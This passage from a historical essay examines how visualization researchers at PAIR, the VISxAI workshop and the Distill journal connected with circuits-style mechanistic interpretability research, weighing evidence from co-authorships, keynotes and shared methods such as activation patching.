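| Martin Wattenberg | What-If Tool, TalkTuner | BERT's geometry, AlphaZero, Othello-GPT | Co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition* |
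| Fernanda Viégas | What-If Tool, TalkTuner | BERT's geometry, Othello-GPT | Co-organizer of a workshop where Olah spoke |
| Shan Carter | TensorFlow Playground | *Activation Atlas*, *Zoom In* | Co-author and colleague of Olah at several employers |
| Adam Pearce | Interactive articles for PAIR | BERT's geometry, AlphaZero | Anthropic employee, co-author of *Circuit Tracing* |
| Arvind Satyanarayan | Comparison of saliency maps with human judgments | Interfaces for InceptionV1 | Co-author and fellow editor of Olah |
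| Been Kim | TCAV | AlphaZero's chess concepts | User of feature visualization code by Olah and others |
| Sebastian Gehrmann | LIT | LSTMVis, causal mediation analysis | Co-author of an early study that used activation patching |
| Hendrik Strobelt | Manifesto on trust in AI | LSTMVis, units in image generators | Co-organizer of a workshop where Olah spoke |
| Fred Hohman | Survey of deep learning visualization | Summit | An acknowledgement in *Zoom In* |

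Only Wattenberg, Carter and Pearce co-wrote papers in the circuits programme. Satyanarayan co-wrote a closely related paper, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which studied the same network as *Zoom In* with many of the same methods two years earlier.

Carter is the clearest example of someone who linked the two communities. He made newspaper graphics before he joined Google, and by 2016 he and Olah had published an interactive diagram of a neural network. He co-wrote *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper on TensorFlow Playground, with PAIR's founders. It ends with the question of whether an environment like the Playground could help researchers as well as students. Carter and Olah tried to do roughly that in later projects, first at Google, then at OpenAI and Anthropic.

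He worked in newspapers before he worked on neural networks, so his career is better evidence of a link with visualization in general than with the academic field. His partnership with Olah also began before PAIR existed.

Some of the influence ran from Olah to PAIR. *GAN Lab* (2018), which Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote with ActiVis's lead developer, Minsuk Kahng, says that Olah's visual essays and Andrej Karpathy's online demos inspired many researchers to build interactive visualizations for beginners. Its main example of such a visualization is TensorFlow Playground.

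Kim's team used feature visualization for TCAV, but she also co-authored *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, which criticizes the circuits researchers' methods.

Strobelt, a visualization researcher, worked on GAN Dissection with David Bau, whose research on the internals of networks developed largely apart from Olah's. GAN Dissection found units in an image generator that corresponded to objects such as trees. Switching off the tree units removed trees from the generated pictures. Circuits researchers want this kind of causal test, but Strobelt's part in it doesn't connect him with the circuits programme.

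### A workshop at IEEE VIS

The Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI) has been part of IEEE VIS since 2018. Its main submissions are "explainables", interactive articles that explain how an AI technique works. Viégas and Strobelt were among the five original organizers. Kim gave the first keynote, on TCAV, in Berlin. In her abstract in the VISxAI (2018) programme, she wrote that interpretability had open questions "calling for visualization community's expertise".

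Olah gave the keynote, "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks", on 21 October 2019. In the VISxAI (2019) abstract, he compares visualization to the microscope, which opened up the study of cells, and asks whether deep learning is close to a similar transition. The "Zoom In" essay appeared about five months later, so visualization researchers were among the first people outside Olah's team to hear the case for circuits.

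Jesse Vig presented his attention displays that same afternoon, and Gehrmann and Satyanarayan were among the workshop's reviewers. It is unclear whether the workshop led to Vig and Gehrmann's 2020 study of gender bias, since the programme doesn't record who talked to whom and the study's method came from statistics.

Most of the later keynotes were about other subjects:

| Year | Speaker | Subject |
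|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Been Kim | TCAV and explanations for non-experts |
| 2019 | Chris Olah | Features and circuits |
| 2020 | Thomas Wolf | Open-source libraries for language models |
| 2021 | David Ha | Web pages as a medium for research |
| 2022 | Ian Johnson | Design patterns for visualizing AI |
| 2023 | Matthew Conlen | Notebooks and interactive essays |
| 2024 | David Bau | Understanding and editing generative models |
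| 2024 | Adam Pearce | Visualization as a way to interact with AI |
| 2025 | Martin Wattenberg | No title in the programme |

Only Olah's and Bau's abstracts are mainly about how networks work internally. Johnson had co-written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but according to the VISxAI (2022) abstract, his talk was about helping machine-learning practitioners and visualization developers work together.

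The articles vary even more. Many explain a general method, such as k-means clustering or Gaussian processes, and don't examine a particular trained network. Others do, and Olah co-wrote an article on interactive similarity overlays in the VISxAI (2021) programme. A regular visitor would have seen some work on neurons and attention, but could easily have missed the work on circuits after 2019.

The workshop kept its ties to PAIR and the founders' Harvard lab. The 2025 edition, in Vienna, closed with a keynote by Wattenberg. VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025) also lists Patch Explorer, a project from Bau's group, and a discussion among three of the original organizers about how visualization and machine learning had changed since 2018. IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth edition for 9 November 2026 in Boston. The six organizers, including Alex Bäuerle of Google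 DeepMind, Catherine Yeh of Harvard, Hohman and Strobelt, planned breakout sessions and live demonstrations.

Two weeks after Olah's keynote, Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, held a week-long seminar on visualization and interpretable machine learning, a more deliberate attempt to bring the fields together. The schedule, *Machine Learning Meets Visualization to Make Artificial Intelligence Interpretable* (2019), gives Kim an hour for the machine-learning perspective and Mennatallah El-Assady, another VISxAI organizer, an hour for the visualization perspective. Much of the remaining time was for group discussion. The schedule has no session on circuits, so it is better evidence of contact between visualization and machine learning in general than of contact with circuits research.

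### PAIR's articles for the public

PAIR publishes interactive essays called AI Explorables. In one, Dixon and Terry describe how saliency maps can reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern in its training data. They add that a subtle or occasional bias can be difficult to see this way. That essay belongs to explainable AI, but PAIR's researchers also wrote about model internals in the same format.

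Bäuerle and James Wexler, the What-If Tool's lead developer, presented "What Does BERT Dream Of?" at the workshop in 2020, according to the VISxAI (2020) programme. They tried to apply the methods behind feature visualization to text. Circuits researchers at Anthropic later cited the article.

Another article, "Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?", is about grokking. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then suddenly does well on new ones after much more training. The VISxAI 2023 programme lists Pearce, Wattenberg and Dixon among the article's authors.

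The article's main example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network could memorize the answer for every pair of numbers, or it could represent each number as a position on a circle and add the angles, which works for pairs that were not in its training data. The article lets readers watch a small network's weights during training. As the network begins to generalize, its weights settle into the regular waves that the circular method requires.

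Neel Nanda and others had already reverse-engineered a network that did modular addition. PAIR's article examined smaller networks and made the mechanism visible to readers who might never read a technical paper. It is one of the best examples of using visualization to explain circuits-style research. But an explanation of how a tiny network does arithmetic would not help someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan.

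A 2024 article, "Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?", did the same for Patchscopes. The *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (VISxAI, 2024) lists Dixon as an author. PAIR was thus still explaining research on model internals to a wider public after its founders stopped leading it.

### Distill

Carter and Olah (2017) announced *Distill*, a journal for clear, interactive explanations of machine learning, supported by OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. They wrote that existing journals couldn't publish interactive visualizations, so this work often didn't count as a real academic contribution. *Distill* later published *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, *Activation Atlas* and *Zoom In*.

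Distill (2018) reported that it had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers by August 2018. Its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping authors with a single article. Satyanarayan, who worked in data visualization and human-computer interaction, joined them that year to handle articles where those fields overlapped with machine learning.

The editors of Distill paused the journal in July 2021. In Distill (2021), they wrote that several volunteers had burned out, partly because the same people had to mentor authors and decide whether to accept their work. They also no longer believed that a journal was what such articles needed. They thought the main obstacle was the great effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills the articles required. They suggested that authors publish their own work or submit it to venues like VISxAI.

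If the editors were right about the skills, it is less surprising that the table lists so few people. Few researchers could both reverse-engineer a network and design a good interface, and a new venue could not quickly increase their number.

Distill is less independent evidence of a link between the two communities than it might appear. Its editors wrote a substantial share of its articles, and Carter, Olah and Satyanarayan both edited the journal and co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The journal and their co-authorship are largely the same tie and shouldn't be counted twice. The encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)* also mentions a criticism, made at the journal's launch, that most of its authors worked for Google.

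Soon after the pause, Olah and his colleagues began publishing their work on language models on a public website run by Anthropic. Visualization researchers and the circuits team no longer shared a journal. VISxAI continued, but it had no later talk about circuits as prominent as Olah's in 2019.

### The case that circuits came from elsewhere

Circuits research grew out of DeepDream, not PAIR. DeepDream was a 2015 project at Google in which Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka exaggerated the patterns a network detected in an image. The technique led to feature visualization and then to *Zoom In*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a network.

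This is a good reason not to call PAIR the source of circuits, but researchers can connect two fields without founding either. Satyanarayan and Johnson came from visualization and helped turn feature visualization into interfaces, and Carter worked on those interfaces before co-writing *Zoom In*. DeepDream explains where the pictures came from, but not why Olah's team put so much work into letting people explore them.

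The motive for much circuits research also came from outside visualization. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that many people entered mechanistic interpretability because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human existence and that understanding its internals could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, most of them shared their findings on blogs, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Wattenberg and Viégas, by contrast, founded PAIR to study the relationship between people and technology.

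People with different motives can still share methods, as Wattenberg did with Anthropic's researchers. The difference in motive is a bigger problem for the claim about venues. Someone who entered the field in 2022 out of concern about AI risk would probably have read the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, and might never have heard of IEEE VIS.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency methods, which were then the main approach to interpretability in computer vision. He was separating his work from one kind of explainable AI method, not from the visualization community, which had recently invited him to give a keynote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability later took up gradient-based attribution again.

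Few people moved between the two communities. None of the workshop's 11 organizers from 2018 to 2026 co-wrote *Zoom In* or *Circuit Tracing*. Carter and Pearce are two of the more than 20 people who wrote *Circuit Tracing*. The table of careers makes such moves look common because it includes only people with some work on both sides. A fair test would count how many of all the people who published at VISxAI or worked at PAIR later worked on circuits, and compare that with the same count for other communities.

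The few people who moved between the two communities had important roles. Carter co-wrote the essay that launched the circuits programme, Wattenberg was a core contributor to its main study of superposition, and Pearce is the third author of *Circuit Tracing*. Their influence may have been larger than their number suggests, but author lists can't show how different those projects would have been without them.

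### Language researchers and the meaning of "mechanistic"

The number of people who crossed also depends on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings of the term:

- A narrow technical meaning requires causal explanations that involve a network's intermediate representations. Vig's gender-bias study and the edits to Othello-GPT qualify, while a probe or an LSTMVis display alone does not.
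- A broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals, which would include LSTMVis, ActiVis and most of PAIR's work on BERT.
- A narrow cultural meaning covers work from the community that grew up around circuits and AI safety. By this standard, Pearce's work at Anthropic counts, but most earlier visualization research does not.
- A broad cultural meaning covers all research on AI interpretability, so almost everyone in the table qualifies automatically.

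People have come to use "mech interp" more broadly. When a reader of the 2026 forum post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* asked whether people applied the term to linear probes, another said yes and linked to posters from that year's main workshop on the subject. Counting by today's broad meaning, instead of the stricter standard of circuits-style interpretability, would therefore make visualization researchers appear to have crossed into a field that had only expanded to include them.

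In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe also give much of the credit to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. These researchers had been publishing analyses of neural networks' internal structure since at least 2016, using probes, attention maps, tests on single neurons and the geometry of representations. Their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, the same year as VISxAI, and quickly became one of the most popular workshops in its field.

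When Olah's team turned from images to language in 2021, its approach was much less new than it had been in computer vision. Language researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the two groups separate communities with largely similar goals. They do not include visualization research among the communities they describe, although they cite PAIR's studies of BERT's geometry and neuron 221.

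The most serious objection to giving visualization researchers a central role is that language researchers may already have been probing networks and intervening on them. If so, circuits researchers had another source for many of the methods that PAIR and its collaborators used.

The groups overlapped, however. LSTMVis was a collaboration between visualization and language researchers, and its co-author Gehrmann worked on both the gender-bias study and LIT. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the gender-bias study and another 2020 paper, led by Atticus Geiger, with the first use of activation patching on neural networks. They note that a popular guide by Nanda instead credited a 2022 study from Bau's group that located and edited facts in GPT models.

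Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher and one of BlackboxNLP's founders, co-wrote both the gender-bias study and the 2022 study. People with a background in visualization therefore helped bring activation patching to neural networks, and circuits researchers later adopted it. But the method reached those researchers through language research, and Geiger's group had developed a similar technique in the same year.
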